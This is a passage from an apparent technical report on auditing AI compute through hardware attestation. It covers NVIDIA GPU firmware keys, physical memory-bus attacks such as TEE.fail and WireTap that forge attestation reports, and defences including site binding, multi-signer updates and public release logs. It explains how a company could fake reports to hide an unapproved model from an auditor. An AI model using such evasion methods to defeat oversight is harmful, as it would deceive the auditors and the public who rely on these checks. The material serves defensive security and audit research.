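The auditor's minimum works only if flawed old firmware can't sign reports that name a newer version. AMD processors use version-dependent keys that are supposed to prevent this. NVIDIA does not document whether the GPU's attestation key changes with its firmware version. Nertney writes only that the GPU generates the key "deterministically at each full chip reset", so the same inputs always produce the same key, but he does not list the inputs.

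According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives the key from a secret in its fuses and "specific firmware measurements". That would make the scheme similar to DICE, with a different key for each firmware build. But this is the researchers' reconstruction, not NVIDIA's specification.

NVIDIA's verifier partly supports their account. It checks that a firmware identifier in the GPU's certificate matches the one in the attestation report, and returns an error if they differ. So the certificate, at least, seems to depend on the firmware. It remains unclear whether the VBIOS affects the key. Gu and colleagues say only that the GPU derives the key after loading the first firmware from the driver. If the VBIOS doesn't affect the key, a GPU would sign with the same key before and after a VBIOS fix, and an attacker who controlled the signing process on the old VBIOS might be able to report the new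 version.

The GPU also has a permanent identity key, which it uses to sign the certificate for its attestation key. After an update, the GPU can therefore certify its new attestation key immediately, whereas an AMD processor's new key needs a certificate from AMD. However, anyone who extracted the identity key could certify a false attestation key for any firmware. An update could not replace the identity key, because it is in the fuses. NVIDIA would have to revoke that GPU's certificate, and the owner would have to replace the GPU.

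NVIDIA says it destroys every copy of each GPU's private identity key during manufacturing. If so, an intruder at NVIDIA could not steal the keys of GPUs already in service, but one who obtained NVIDIA's certificate-signing keys could still create false identities. AMD, by contrast, must keep enough data to compute its processors' signing keys.

### Hopper firmware 1.8.0

Withdrawing a manifest stops an old firmware version from passing attestation, but the GPU can still run that version unless the hardware blocks it. NVIDIA writes in a technical blog post that its Turing and Ampere generations, which came before Hopper, introduced "firmware revocation". Nertney describes a separate chip on Ampere systems that checks whether firmware is still valid.

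NVIDIA may have used such a mechanism in the Hopper firmware bundle 1.8.0. According to a note in the compatibility matrix, NVIDIA does not support downgrading from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier for customers who use its Secure AI features. The note doesn't include a reason or specify whether the hardware blocks the older firmware. "Not supported" could mean only that NVIDIA won't help if a downgrade goes wrong, so an auditor who relies on the rule should still check the VBIOS version in every report.

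The change is also harder to avoid than the note suggests, because NVIDIA's 580 driver release requires firmware 1.8.0 on H100 and H200 GPUs in confidential mode. A customer who wants a fix in that driver series may have to ask the provider to install the new firmware first, and the provider may not be able to return to the older version afterward.

Providers have reason to want to undo firmware updates, because updates can introduce faults. With version 1.6.0, a GPU or switch could disappear from the server's internal connection when the power was cycled. NVIDIA fixed this in 1.7.0. If a similar fault appeared in 1.8.0, the provider would have to wait for a newer release. AMD's provisional updates avoid this problem because an operator can undo them. A provider could reduce the risk of the Hopper update by installing 1.8.0 on a few servers first.

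### When a repair looks like tampering

A change to a healthy GPU can also make it fail attestation. Some Hopper GPUs have faults in their high-bandwidth memory, which has several channels. NVIDIA says in an advisory that its diagnostics can permanently turn off a faulty channel by setting fuses. The GPU then works normally, and the owner does not have to return it.

However, the repair changes the GPU's measurements, and drivers before 550.127.05 did not accept the new values as valid. NVIDIA lists five affected drivers, from 550.54.14 to 550.113. A repaired GPU with one of these drivers could fail attestation even though nobody had tampered with it. NVIDIA's solution is to install 550.127.05 or later.

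This error is the opposite of the one in Red Hat's ticket, where a processor passed most checks despite an incomplete update. Here the verifier correctly detected a change in the hardware but had no reference value to show that it was harmless. A version number would probably not have changed. The troubleshooting guide advises users to replace a system if a mismatch persists with supported software in production mode, so a user could have discarded a GPU that NVIDIA had repaired to avoid replacing it.

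A dishonest provider could also use the advisory to blame memory repair for any mismatch on an affected driver. NVIDIA suggests that customers show the advisory to their security teams, but it cannot prove that a particular GPU has had the repair. The auditor should ask the provider to install the newer driver and produce a fresh report. If the GPU still fails, memory repair no longer explains the result.

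### An eight-GPU server

Large models need several GPUs that exchange data quickly. In NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, a provider can assign eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches, the chips that connect them, to one confidential virtual machine. The GPUs encrypt data they exchange with the host but not data they send one another through the switches. A flawed switch could therefore expose the model's data, so the auditor needs attestation from the switches too.

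NVIDIA's *Releases*, a change log for the certificate status service, dates support for the H100 to July 2023 and for NVSwitches to August 2024. Between those dates, a verifier could use the service to check for revoked GPU firmware but not for revoked switch firmware.

The network cards use a separate system. The IETF page shows that the manifest for one ConnectX-7 card contains a configuration value and four hashes, in a different format from the GPU manifests. It is signed through a separate certificate chain, in which the certificate for ConnectX-7 manifests is valid until the end of 2039. If NVIDIA uses one such certificate for many firmware versions, revoking it would withdraw all of them at once. The network-card documentation also has its own release schedule, and NVIDIA (2026) published version 5.0 of the attestation guide in March.

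Suppose the AI company's server has one host platform, eight GPUs, four switches and eight network cards. For each part i, let dᵢ be the latest date up to which it has every published security fix. The date for the whole server is then

D = min(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

The dates in this example are invented.

| Part | Source of reference values | Who installs updates | Has all fixes up to |
|---|---|---|---|
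| Host processors | Intel | Provider | February 2026 |
| GPU firmware loaded by the driver | NVIDIA driver manifest | AI company | June 2026 |
| VBIOS on seven GPUs | NVIDIA VBIOS manifests | Provider | April 2026 |
| VBIOS on the eighth GPU | NVIDIA VBIOS manifests | Provider | August 2025 |
| Four NVSwitches | NVIDIA switch manifests | Provider | April 2026 |
| Eight network cards | NVIDIA network-card manifests | Provider | December 2025 |

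The server is current only to August 2025 because of one GPU, perhaps a spare that a technician installed after a failure. All eight GPUs could still pass attestation if NVIDIA had not revoked the older VBIOS manifest. The old GPU could expose the other GPUs' data because they send it unencrypted data during the job.

A small failure rate adds up across this many devices. If each of the 21 devices independently had a 1% chance of missing an update, the chance of at least one miss would be 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%. In practice, providers often update a whole server together, so misses would tend to occur together, but the auditor still has to check every device.

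How much a part's old firmware matters depends on the claim being checked. The network cards in the example are older than most of the other parts, but their firmware should not expose the model's data if software in the guest properly encrypts network traffic before it reaches them. NVIDIA's confidential modes also don't support the feature that lets network cards read GPU memory directly. The old firmware would matter if the auditor relied on the cards to record how much data left the server.

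The host processor matters more than the GPU because trust in the GPU depends on it. The confidential virtual machine on the host holds the session keys, sends commands to the GPU and often runs the verifier. Someone who has stolen the processor's attestation keys could therefore mislead the auditor about the GPU as well. A policy that rejects revoked GPU firmware immediately but accepts year-old processor data would leave the processor, the weaker part, unprotected.

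The auditor must also check that the devices belong together. GPU results can include the GPU's connections to the switches, which could help confirm that the attested switches are the ones the job uses. Without such a check, the provider might be able to submit good reports from another server's switches.

### Blackwell and other accelerators

NVIDIA's August 2025 release supports confidential mode on two Blackwell GPUs, the B200 and the newly added RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper. The B200 needs firmware 1.2.0, and the RTX PRO 6000 needs a VBIOS with its own version number. Both require version 2.6.0 or later of the local verifier, so a customer has to update the checking software as well as the firmware.

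In that release, a confidential virtual machine could use only one Blackwell GPU, a limit NVIDIA described as temporary. The eight-GPU mode worked only on Hopper. Blackwell also lacked key rotation, which replaces the session keys during a long job.

Some of NVIDIA's definitions don't cover its newer GPUs. In *GPU Claims*, the architecture check is true only for Ampere or Hopper, and the troubleshooting guide has an error code for any other architecture. An auditor who followed these definitions literally would reject a healthy Blackwell GPU. The start-up process may have changed too. Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that, from Blackwell on, a different security engine can start the GPU's main control processor. They experimented on the H100, so their account of its keys may not fully apply to Blackwell.

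NVIDIA's rack-scale Grace-Blackwell systems have more parts to track. Their compute trays combine processors, GPUs and network devices, while their switch trays connect the GPUs and run their own operating system (NVIDIA, 2025). The same date formula applies to a rack, but one old tray can hold back a much larger machine.

Gu and colleagues mention work on confidential computing for other AI chips, including intelligence processing units and neural processing units, where designers generally have more freedom to change the hardware than researchers do with commercial GPUs. If the AI company moved its model to accelerators from Google, AMD or another maker, the auditor could not assume that they work like NVIDIA's, and would need to know which firmware the reports cover, how the maker withdraws a bad version, and whether old firmware can sign as if it were new firmware.

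## What can be done about physical attacks that no update stops?

The flaws described so far were mistakes, and the chipmakers fixed many of them. Three attacks on server TEEs that researchers published in 2025 instead exploit a deliberate design choice. Intel and AMD server processors encrypt memory in a way that is fast and works for very large memories, but gives weak protection against someone who can open the server. The encryption engine is part of the processor's circuitry, so no update can replace it.

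### Why the same data looks the same in memory

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules. Anyone with access to the inside of a server can put a device called an interposer between a module and its slot, so TEEs encrypt data before it leaves the processor.

Early SGX, which Intel designed for PCs, gave each 64-byte block of memory a version number that changed with every write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024), a research proposal for a new kind of memory protection, summarises the encryption as

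C = P ⊕ AES(address || version)

where P is the data, C is the encrypted result, AES is a standard cipher with a secret key, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. If the processor wrote the same data twice, an observer saw two unrelated results. The processor also kept a check value for each block and a tree of further values that protected the version numbers, with the top of the tree inside the chip. This stopped replay, in which an attacker puts an old block back into memory, because the old version number no longer fitted the tree.

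The tree used up memory and slowed programs down. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in March 2021) explains that each extra level multiplied the protected memory by eight, but the processor had to fetch the levels from memory. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the server design was meant to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The old design would have needed four more levels for that 2,048-fold increase, unless Intel also enlarged the storage on the chip.

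Intel removed the tree and the version numbers. Its server processors use a method called AES-XTS, and AMD uses a close relative. In simplified form,

C = AES(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where T depends only on the address and a secret key. The same data at the same address now always gives the same result until the key changes. This is deterministic encryption. An observer can't simply decrypt the memory, but can see when a value comes back, and can sometimes work out what it is if there are only a few possibilities.

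Johnson and colleagues at Intel disclosed in a table in their paper that the server design has no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks. A note under the table adds that the data stays confidential only if the attacker sees the encrypted memory once, and not while the system is changing it.

### Four attacks on the memory bus

The table includes BadRAM, an earlier attack that AMD could fix. A CVE is a public identifier for a security flaw, and DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

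| Attack | Target | Equipment, with physical access | Result | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Possible access to protected memory | AMD added a firmware check at start-up |
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Interposer for under €50 | On SGX, reading and writing protected memory | Out of scope; Intel plans no CVE but suggests an integrity mode on newer processors |
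| WireTap (2025) | SGX with DDR4 | Interposer made from second-hand electronics | An SGX attestation key | Out of scope; Intel plans no CVE |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Interposer for under $1,000 | Intel's platform signing key; a guest's own keys on AMD | Out of scope; AMD plans no mitigation |

The prices matter because vendors and users had often assumed that such attacks required expensive laboratories. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment, but they built theirs with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, a device that records electrical signals. The Battering RAM hardware cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. SecurityWeek gives the $10 figure for BadRAM.

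WireTap extracted a key in less than 45 minutes, SC Media reports, and the key could have let an attacker into the blockchain networks Phala and SECRET and the storage network Crust. Its researchers suggested several defences, including faster memory buses, according to SecurityWeek. Faster buses did not stop TEE.fail, which followed within weeks and worked on DDR5, a faster memory than DDR4 (The Hacker News, 2025).

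### Why a start-up check stopped only BadRAM

BadRAM and Battering RAM both depend on aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. A processor may block one address but not the other, so an attacker can use the alias to bypass the processor's access controls.

Although BadRAM was a physical attack, AMD could respond with the usual firmware fix and proof of that fix, because the attack's aliases already existed when the machine started. The firmware could check for aliases before enabling SEV-SNP and include the result in the attestation report. A relying party could then refuse machines that had not done the check.

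Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during start-up and creates aliases later, which Shen and Qin describe as evading the boot-time check. The attestation report would still correctly record that the firmware had found no aliases, but an auditor could not learn from it whether any appeared after start-up.

Intel's server design had a similar gap. Johnson and colleagues describe a marker, stored with each block's error-correction data, that lets the processor detect at run time when an ordinary address and a protected address lead to the same memory. They wrote that no hardware could detect such an alias between two protected addresses at run time, so trusted firmware checks for it once, during boot. All SGX enclaves on a machine also share one memory key, which makes an alias between protected addresses more useful to an attacker.

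### A forged report with every patch in place

On Intel machines, TEE.fail extracted the provisioning certification key by observing encrypted memory during a single signature. A platform uses this key to certify its attestation keys, and Intel keeps it in a small, dedicated enclave. With the key, Chuang and colleagues could certify attestation keys they had made themselves and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer.

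The extracted key came from a fully patched machine with the status "UpToDate", so the reports forged with it had the same status. Version-dependent keys do not help, because this key belonged to the newest version. A dishonest owner has a good reason to install every update promptly, since a key from a fully patched machine passes the strictest policy.

A forger can also choose what the report contains. The measurement of the guest image is data that the signature covers, and the version of the TDX module seems to be too. If an auditor required the corrected module from recovery 21, a computer that isn't running TDX could send a report that lists it.

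*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies SGX and TDX as TEEs that keep their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. On AMD's Zen 5, Chuang and colleagues instead took signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not hide the memory bus.

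AMD's attestation report would still be genuine after such an attack, which is better than a forged report but may not protect the relying party. If the guest had put the hash of its public key in the report, an attacker with the matching private key could impersonate the guest in every later message.

Protecting the attestation keys would not be enough on Intel either, as attacks on the SECRET network show. In 2022, SGX.Fail extracted the network's master secret through a flaw that Intel could patch. Chuang and colleagues later obtained it again by reading a private key from SECRET's enclave, without needing the platform's signing key.

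### How a GPU report from another computer passed

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues combined a forged TDX report with a genuine GPU report from a different computer, without breaking any key inside an NVIDIA GPU. They tested this on two applications built with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software under TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

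*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that nothing ties a GPU's attestation report to a particular virtual machine, so an attacker can present a report from a GPU that the virtual machine isn't using. A fresh nonce doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward the nonce to that other GPU and return its signed answer.

Normally the processor's report closes this gap by attesting to the driver and verifier in the guest. With a forged processor report, the AI company could submit GPU reports for the approved model and safety filter while running another model on unprotected GPUs.

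NVIDIA could perhaps include the host's identity in the GPU's report, which would stop a company from borrowing reports from an unrelated computer. But an owner with a genuine GPU in the same server could still run the driver outside the TEE and read whatever the driver handles. The change would mainly force a dishonest company to have a real GPU for every one it claimed, which helps an auditor count GPUs more than it helps them learn what the GPUs compute.

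### Does the vendors' threat model cover the auditor?

Intel and AMD reply that they never promised protection against these physical attacks. Intel cites its 2021 paper in its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, and it kept the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigations.

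This is a reasonable answer for many customers. A bank that rents confidential virtual machines from a large cloud provider mostly worries about remote intruders, other tenants and administrators who never enter the server hall. Locked doors protect well enough against interposers, and in exchange for relying on them, the bank gets a TEE with a terabyte of fast memory. The vendors also disclosed the limits years before anyone demonstrated the attacks.

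People bought trusted execution environments (TEEs) so that they would not have to trust the provider running the hardware. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEEs as separating who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Intel's paper begins with hardware owners who would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us" not to reveal their data, even intentionally. But a provider willing to reveal data intentionally could also send a technician with an interposer. The promise is consistent with the threat model only if the provider guards its buildings honestly while some of its software or staff misbehaves.

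Users of many blockchain networks have no provider to trust, because anyone can join from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation. BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum, handles millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

For the auditor, the answer depends on who owns the servers. In the example, the AI company rents its accelerators, so it cannot normally reach the memory modules. The vendors' argument holds fairly well there, provided that the cloud provider has no interest in helping its customer cheat. (A provider that depends on one very large customer may have such an interest.)

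The argument for treating physical attacks as out of scope fails completely if the AI company runs its own data centre. The company being audited can open every machine, and the equipment for an attack costs almost nothing compared with the accelerators. Attestation that excludes these attacks was never designed for the auditor's purpose. Until someone independent controls access to the servers, the auditor should treat an Intel report as little more than the company's own word.

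### Revoking or replacing a stolen key

Intel issues the certificates for its platforms' signing keys, so Intel would have to revoke a stolen key for verifiers in general. Somebody has to notice the theft first, which is as hard as it was on Milan, and the thief can remove the interposer afterwards.

The certificate identifies the platform, so a verifier that records these identifiers might notice one processor apparently running in two places, or as a hundred different machines. This could catch a careless thief, but it would not catch an owner who uses the key only to forge reports for the machine it came from.

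Requiring a different listed chip for each machine, as with Milan, would slow cheating here too. At WireTap's figure of 45 minutes per chip, extracting keys from 1,000 chips would take 750 hours, or about a month of continuous work with one device. Fitting and removing the interposer would add to that time.

Vendors have said little about revoking individual chips. Intel does not mention it in its announcements on the attacks, and Sakurai points out that revocation depends on someone reporting the compromise to the vendor, who may take time to act. In the Intel forum thread *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod asked which recovery steps Intel supports, how long they take and when verifiers would start rejecting the stolen key, but the thread shows no reply.

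A TCB recovery can also retire a stolen key, which then matches only an old TCB level. But a recovery that changes only the TDX module may leave the key unchanged. Even if the key does change, the machine's owner can repeat the attack to steal the new one, because the memory encryption has not changed.

The default reference data delays this remedy too. Recovery 19 did not affect 5th-generation Xeons, so a key stolen from one at the recovery 18 level would have passed as "UpToDate" with default data until 12 August 2026, more than nine months after TEE.fail became public. With early data, it would have shown as out of date from August 2025. To limit how long stolen keys stay useful, Intel would need to run recoveries on a schedule, even without a new flaw, and relying parties would need to use early data. Intel has announced no such plan in its statements on these attacks.

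### Inspecting the machines

An auditor could send inspectors to look for interposers and put seals on the servers. Elod asked Intel about a similar plan and said its main weakness was that someone could have stolen the key months or years before, perhaps from a second-hand processor. Inspecting the server would not reveal that earlier theft.

The owner would therefore have to replace the keys after the inspection, which seems possible on Intel servers with several processor packages. Johnson and colleagues explain that such a server generates its root keys at random, often in the field, and registers them with Intel. The owner can delete these keys and register a new set. A sensible order would be to inspect the server, seal it, generate new keys and then accept only those. If the owner generated the keys before sealing the server, someone could steal them in between.

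New keys do not cancel the old certificate, so the auditor must also reject the earlier identity. This works only if the new identity has a different identifier. Otherwise, a key stolen before the inspection could still match an approved machine. Sakurai mentions Intel's factory reset as a precaution at deployment, but lists resettable identifiers as future work.

Inspections also have to continue, because broken seals or missing camera footage would be the only sign of a later theft of the keys. The auditor would have to replace the keys after any unexplained gap, without knowing whether anybody had stolen them.

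### Tying a chip to a known site

Most of the work since TEE.fail has gone into proving who holds a machine. If a verifier accepts only chips in a trusted data centre, it will reject a key stolen from a processor elsewhere, even if the theft is undetected.

Several schemes do this, and Sakurai compares them. (A TPM is a separate security chip, or software that imitates one, which signs measurements of a computer.)

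| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP only; not clearly open to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, or another party that signs for it | SGX and TDX only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data centre operator, through a TPM | Adds the TPM's own flaws and a delay of about 300 to 550 milliseconds |
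| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations that vote on a shared register | Needs costly measures such as witnesses on site |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that signs a chip's identifier | A prototype; tested on emulated hardware for Arm |

*Mind The Gap*, from Flashbots, a company that works on Ethereum, describes Data Center Execution Assurance as combining two roots of trust, one from the chipmaker and one from the data centre operator. Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, leaves out the TPM. The organisation signs a certificate for each processor's identifier, and the verifier takes about five milliseconds to compare that identifier with the one in the attestation data. The organisation can revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. The comparison works even against someone with a stolen Intel key, because Intel's certificate ties that key to the processor it came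 from.

Intel's main practical response is the ownership endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July 2026 draft standard by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, defines it as a signed statement that one platform belongs to a named owner. Each statement has an expiry date, which Intel's tool sets to five years by default, though the draft recommends short periods and suggests renewal alongside TCB recoveries. An owner might sell the server before a five-year statement expires. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced the tool's first version, which extracts the platform identities that such statements need.

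None of these schemes protects against an attacker inside the trusted site, and Sakurai explicitly excludes that case. If the AI company being audited owns the data centre, its signature only confirms that it holds the machine. The Intel draft allows someone other than the owner to sign, so an inspection body could seal a server, vouch for it, and refuse to renew the statement if a later visit found the seal broken. The auditor would then rely on guards and inspectors as much as on the chip.

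### Changing the memory encryption

Only new hardware can remove the weakness itself. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them microcode cannot update the memory encryption engine in current processors. Chipmakers would have to produce new chips, and owners would have to buy them.

Part of the lost protection has already returned on some Intel processors. The integrity mode that Intel suggests against Battering RAM is available on 5th-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 models with P-cores. According to Intel (2026), the processor stores a short authentication code (the paper gives both 28 and 29 bits) with each block of memory. It computes the code from the encrypted data, some status bits, a secret key and a value that depends on the address, so data written through one address and read through another should fail the check. The codes take space from error correction, so an operator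 who turns the mode on gives up some reliability.

However, the mode has no version numbers, so an old block put back at the same address with its old authentication code should still pass the check. *Secure Scattered Memory* makes the same point about authentication codes in general. The mode also does not hide repeated values, which were all that WireTap and TEE.fail needed. An auditor might require the mode to protect against aliasing, but it would not stop attackers from stealing attestation keys.

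Software can hide some of the repetition. WireTap proposes putting enough random data in each encrypted block and encrypting the signature inside the attestation report. Intel could make such changes to its signing enclave and raise the enclave's version number, so that verifiers could require the new version. Other programs that keep secrets in memory would need similar changes, as the attack on SECRET's enclave showed.

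It is still unclear whether hardware can provide full protection without an unacceptable loss of speed. *Secure Scattered Memory* claims replay protection with 10% more running time than AES-XTS. A customer with valuable secrets might accept that, but the result is for a research design that is not on sale. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for hardware fixes, and notes that Intel discontinued the more resistant PC version of SGX partly because of its performance.

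## Who can authorise an update, and how is a harmful one caught?

No update can change the memory encryption, but most of the other repairs described so far arrived as firmware or microcode signed by the manufacturer. A signed update can also remove protection. AMD repaired its microcode check with one, and anyone with AMD's private key could disable the check the same way. Without updates, a flaw like the one in Milan's boot code is permanent, but allowing updates adds the holder of the signing key to the trusted computing base, along with anyone who can steal the key or pressure its holder.

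So far the auditor has suspected the cloud provider or the AI company and trusted the chipmaker. That is probably reasonable in a commercial audit, but much less so if the auditor works for a government and the chipmaker is based in a rival country.

### Four ways an update can do harm

A thief who copies a signing key can sign firmware that every chip relying on that key will accept. The vendor may not notice, because copying a key leaves the original in place.

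A government might instead order the vendor to sign a weakened version and forbid it from telling anyone. Better protection for the signing key would not prevent this, because the vendor itself signs the update.

An update can cause harm by accident. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the company's cloud service for AI requests, gives the example of a new software version that adds routine logging and accidentally records users' private data. Outside researchers would have no way to detect this in an ordinary cloud service.

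The vendor can also harm some users by withholding a fix from them, particularly once attackers have worked out the flaw from the fix. Some delay between groups is normal. For example, AMD gave its customers the EntrySign fix about seven weeks before telling the public. A vendor could also send a weakened update to a single customer.

| Defence | Stolen key | Coerced vendor | Mistaken update | Withheld update |
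|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several signers | The thief needs several keys | Helps if the signers answer to different governments | Helps if each signer reviews the code | Makes it easier, since more people can refuse |
| Owner's countersignature | The thief needs the owner's key too | Helps if the owner can examine the update | Gives the owner time to test | No help |
| Revoking a key in fuses | Helps after discovery | No help | No help | No help |
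| Waiting period | Gives time to notice | Gives time to notice | Gives time to find the fault | No help, and delays urgent fixes |
| Reproducible build | Shows that the program differs from its public source | Same | Finds faults in the build, but not in the source | No help |
| Public log | Reveals the forged release, if machines or clients demand a log entry | Reveals the weakened release | Lets outsiders look for the fault | Shows that a fix exists, but not who received it |

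### Several signatures

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short algorithm for an update that needs k signatures from a list of n signers. The processor computes a hash of the new firmware and goes through the signatures one at a time, skipping any signer who is not on the list or has already been counted. Once it has found k valid signatures, it accepts the update.

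When an update needs signatures from k of n signers, raising k makes harmful firmware harder to install but repairs easier to block. Installing harmful firmware takes k keys, while n − k + 1 signers can block a repair by refusing to sign.

| Signatures required, out of 5 | Keys needed to install harmful firmware | Refusals needed to block a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

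Suppose each signer's key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen during the chip's life. With a single signer, the risk of a forged update is 5%. If any one of five signers can approve an update, the risk rises to about 23%. If the chip requires signatures from three of the five, it falls to about 0.12%. The benefit would be smaller if the signers all kept their keys in the same type of device, because one flaw could then expose every key. Five signers who all rely on one engineer's review add little protection against mistakes.

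The number of approvals required can depend on the type of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within a permitted range.

An owner's countersignature is a special case in which the vendor and the machine's owner must both sign an update. It stops a thief who has only the vendor's key from authorising one, and it lets a cloud provider test an update before any of its machines will accept it. It gives little assurance to an auditor who suspects the owner. The auditor could ask to be the second signer instead, but could then block urgent security fixes, and most operators would probably refuse.

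### Why a leaked key can remain usable

In spring 2023, an extortion group published files stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops. The files included private keys for signing MSI's firmware and keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first BIOS code a computer runs.

If a leaked key only signs update packages, and the program that checks them can be updated, the manufacturer can distribute a new version of that program with a different public key. A leaked Boot Guard key is harder to replace, because the computer maker sets fuses in the chipset to a hash of its own public key before the machine leaves the factory. At every start, the hardware checks the key that comes with the firmware against this hash. Nobody can clear a fuse, so neither MSI nor Intel could make the affected machines reject the leaked key. Intel's own signing keys were not in the leak, because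 each computer maker creates its own Boot Guard keys.

The industry has not stopped losing such keys. In 2025, private Boot Guard keys turned up in firmware packages from the laptop maker Clevo.

A chip designer can prepare for a leak by giving the chip spare keys. Caliptra's fuse map, with its masks for revoking manufacturers' keys, allows for this. In general, the method works as follows:

1. Before production, the manufacturer creates several key pairs, say four, and stores the private keys in separate places. The factory sets fuses to a hash of the list of public keys.
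2. The manufacturer signs its firmware with key 1.
3. If key 1 leaks, the manufacturer signs new firmware with key 2. This firmware sets the fuse that revokes key 1.
4. From then on, the boot code rejects anything signed with key 1.

With four keys, the manufacturer can revoke three leaked ones and still have one left to sign updates. The manufacturer also has to get the new firmware onto each machine, and an operator who wants to use a stolen key will not install that firmware. The auditor would therefore want the attestation report to include the state of the revocation fuses.

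Revoking a signing key can also come too late. If a thief had already used AMD's firmware-signing key to sign an image as version 255 and extract a chip's root secret, revoking the key would not make that secret safe again.

Sending every chip a message that revokes the key has a similar problem. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that a device's owner controls what information reaches it and could block any signal to stop. They conclude that a reliable remote off switch needs a permission that expires unless someone renews it.

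### Waiting periods and reproducible builds

A machine or verifier can enforce a waiting period, accepting an update only after it has been public for a fixed time. If someone steals the vendor's key and uses it to publish an update, the vendor has time to notice and raise the alarm before any machine runs it. A verifier can enforce the delay more easily than a chip, which needs a clock that its owner cannot alter.

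The delay between publishing an update and installing it also holds up urgent repairs, and attackers can study the fix in the meantime. Several signers could be allowed to shorten the delay in an emergency, but a thief or a government would then try to create an emergency.

Reproducible builds let outsiders check that the program a chip runs was built from the source code that people read. The vendor publishes the source code, the exact versions of its tools and the build instructions. Other people then build the program and compare its hash with the vendor's. If the hashes match, nobody tampered with the program during the vendor's build, unless the shared tools were compromised. A bug or back door in the source code passes this test, so someone still has to read the code.

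The auditor cannot do this for NVIDIA's closed GPU firmware. The best substitute is to use a public log to check that the auditor's GPUs run the same program as everyone else's.

### How Apple uses a public log

A public release log is a list of permitted programs to which the operator can add entries but from which it cannot remove any without detection. Many logs do this with a tree of hashes. For four releases with hashes a, b, c and d, the top of the tree is

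top = H( H(a || b) || H(c || d) )

To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies d and H(a || b). Anyone can recompute the top and compare it with the value they already trust. With about a million releases, a proof takes 20 hashes. A second type of proof shows that a newer top value covers the entire older list, unchanged.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) uses a log to decide which servers may receive private data. When an iPhone has an AI request that is too demanding for the phone itself, it sends the request to a PCC server, which Apple calls a node. According to Apple, this happens in roughly four steps:

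1. The phone asks for servers, and a load balancer returns a small set of nodes that are likely to be free. The load balancer has no information that identifies the user.
2. The phone checks each node's certificate, which is issued only after Apple has inspected the hardware.
3. The phone compares each node's attested measurements with the releases in the public log.
4. The phone encrypts the key to its request so that only the nodes that passed both checks can read it.

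Because of the check in step 3, a thief with Apple's code-signing key could not collect requests just by running altered software on a PCC server. The thief would also have to add that software to the log, where other people could see it.

Apple also makes it hard to send one person's requests to a particular server. An outside company relays the requests and hides the phone's internet address, and each request carries a one-time credential that does not reveal the user. Someone targeting one journalist with a harmful release would therefore have to run it on many servers and expose many other users, which makes discovery more likely.

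The log is useful only if somebody examines the releases. Apple offers rewards for important findings. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools it supplies, which let researchers list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download the programs and boot a release in a virtual machine.

### What Apple's log does not prevent

The log records a harmful release but does not stop Apple from making one. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of adding it to the log, or once relevant software updates are available, if that is sooner. Until then, outsiders may have only a hash, and phones can start sending data to the new software before any researcher has seen it. The log still guarantees that the evidence will remain, which might deter a vendor that cares about its reputation, but not necessarily a government that needs the harmful version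 for only a month.

Apple publishes the compiled programs that its servers run, but only part of the source code. Researchers therefore cannot rebuild a whole release and have to find any problem by reverse-engineering the compiled programs.

The check also works only if the nodes' measurements are genuine. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that attestation gives users limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple, or a government that could compel it, might certify a machine that reports a logged release while running something else. Apple also supplies the phone's software and could remove the check in an update.

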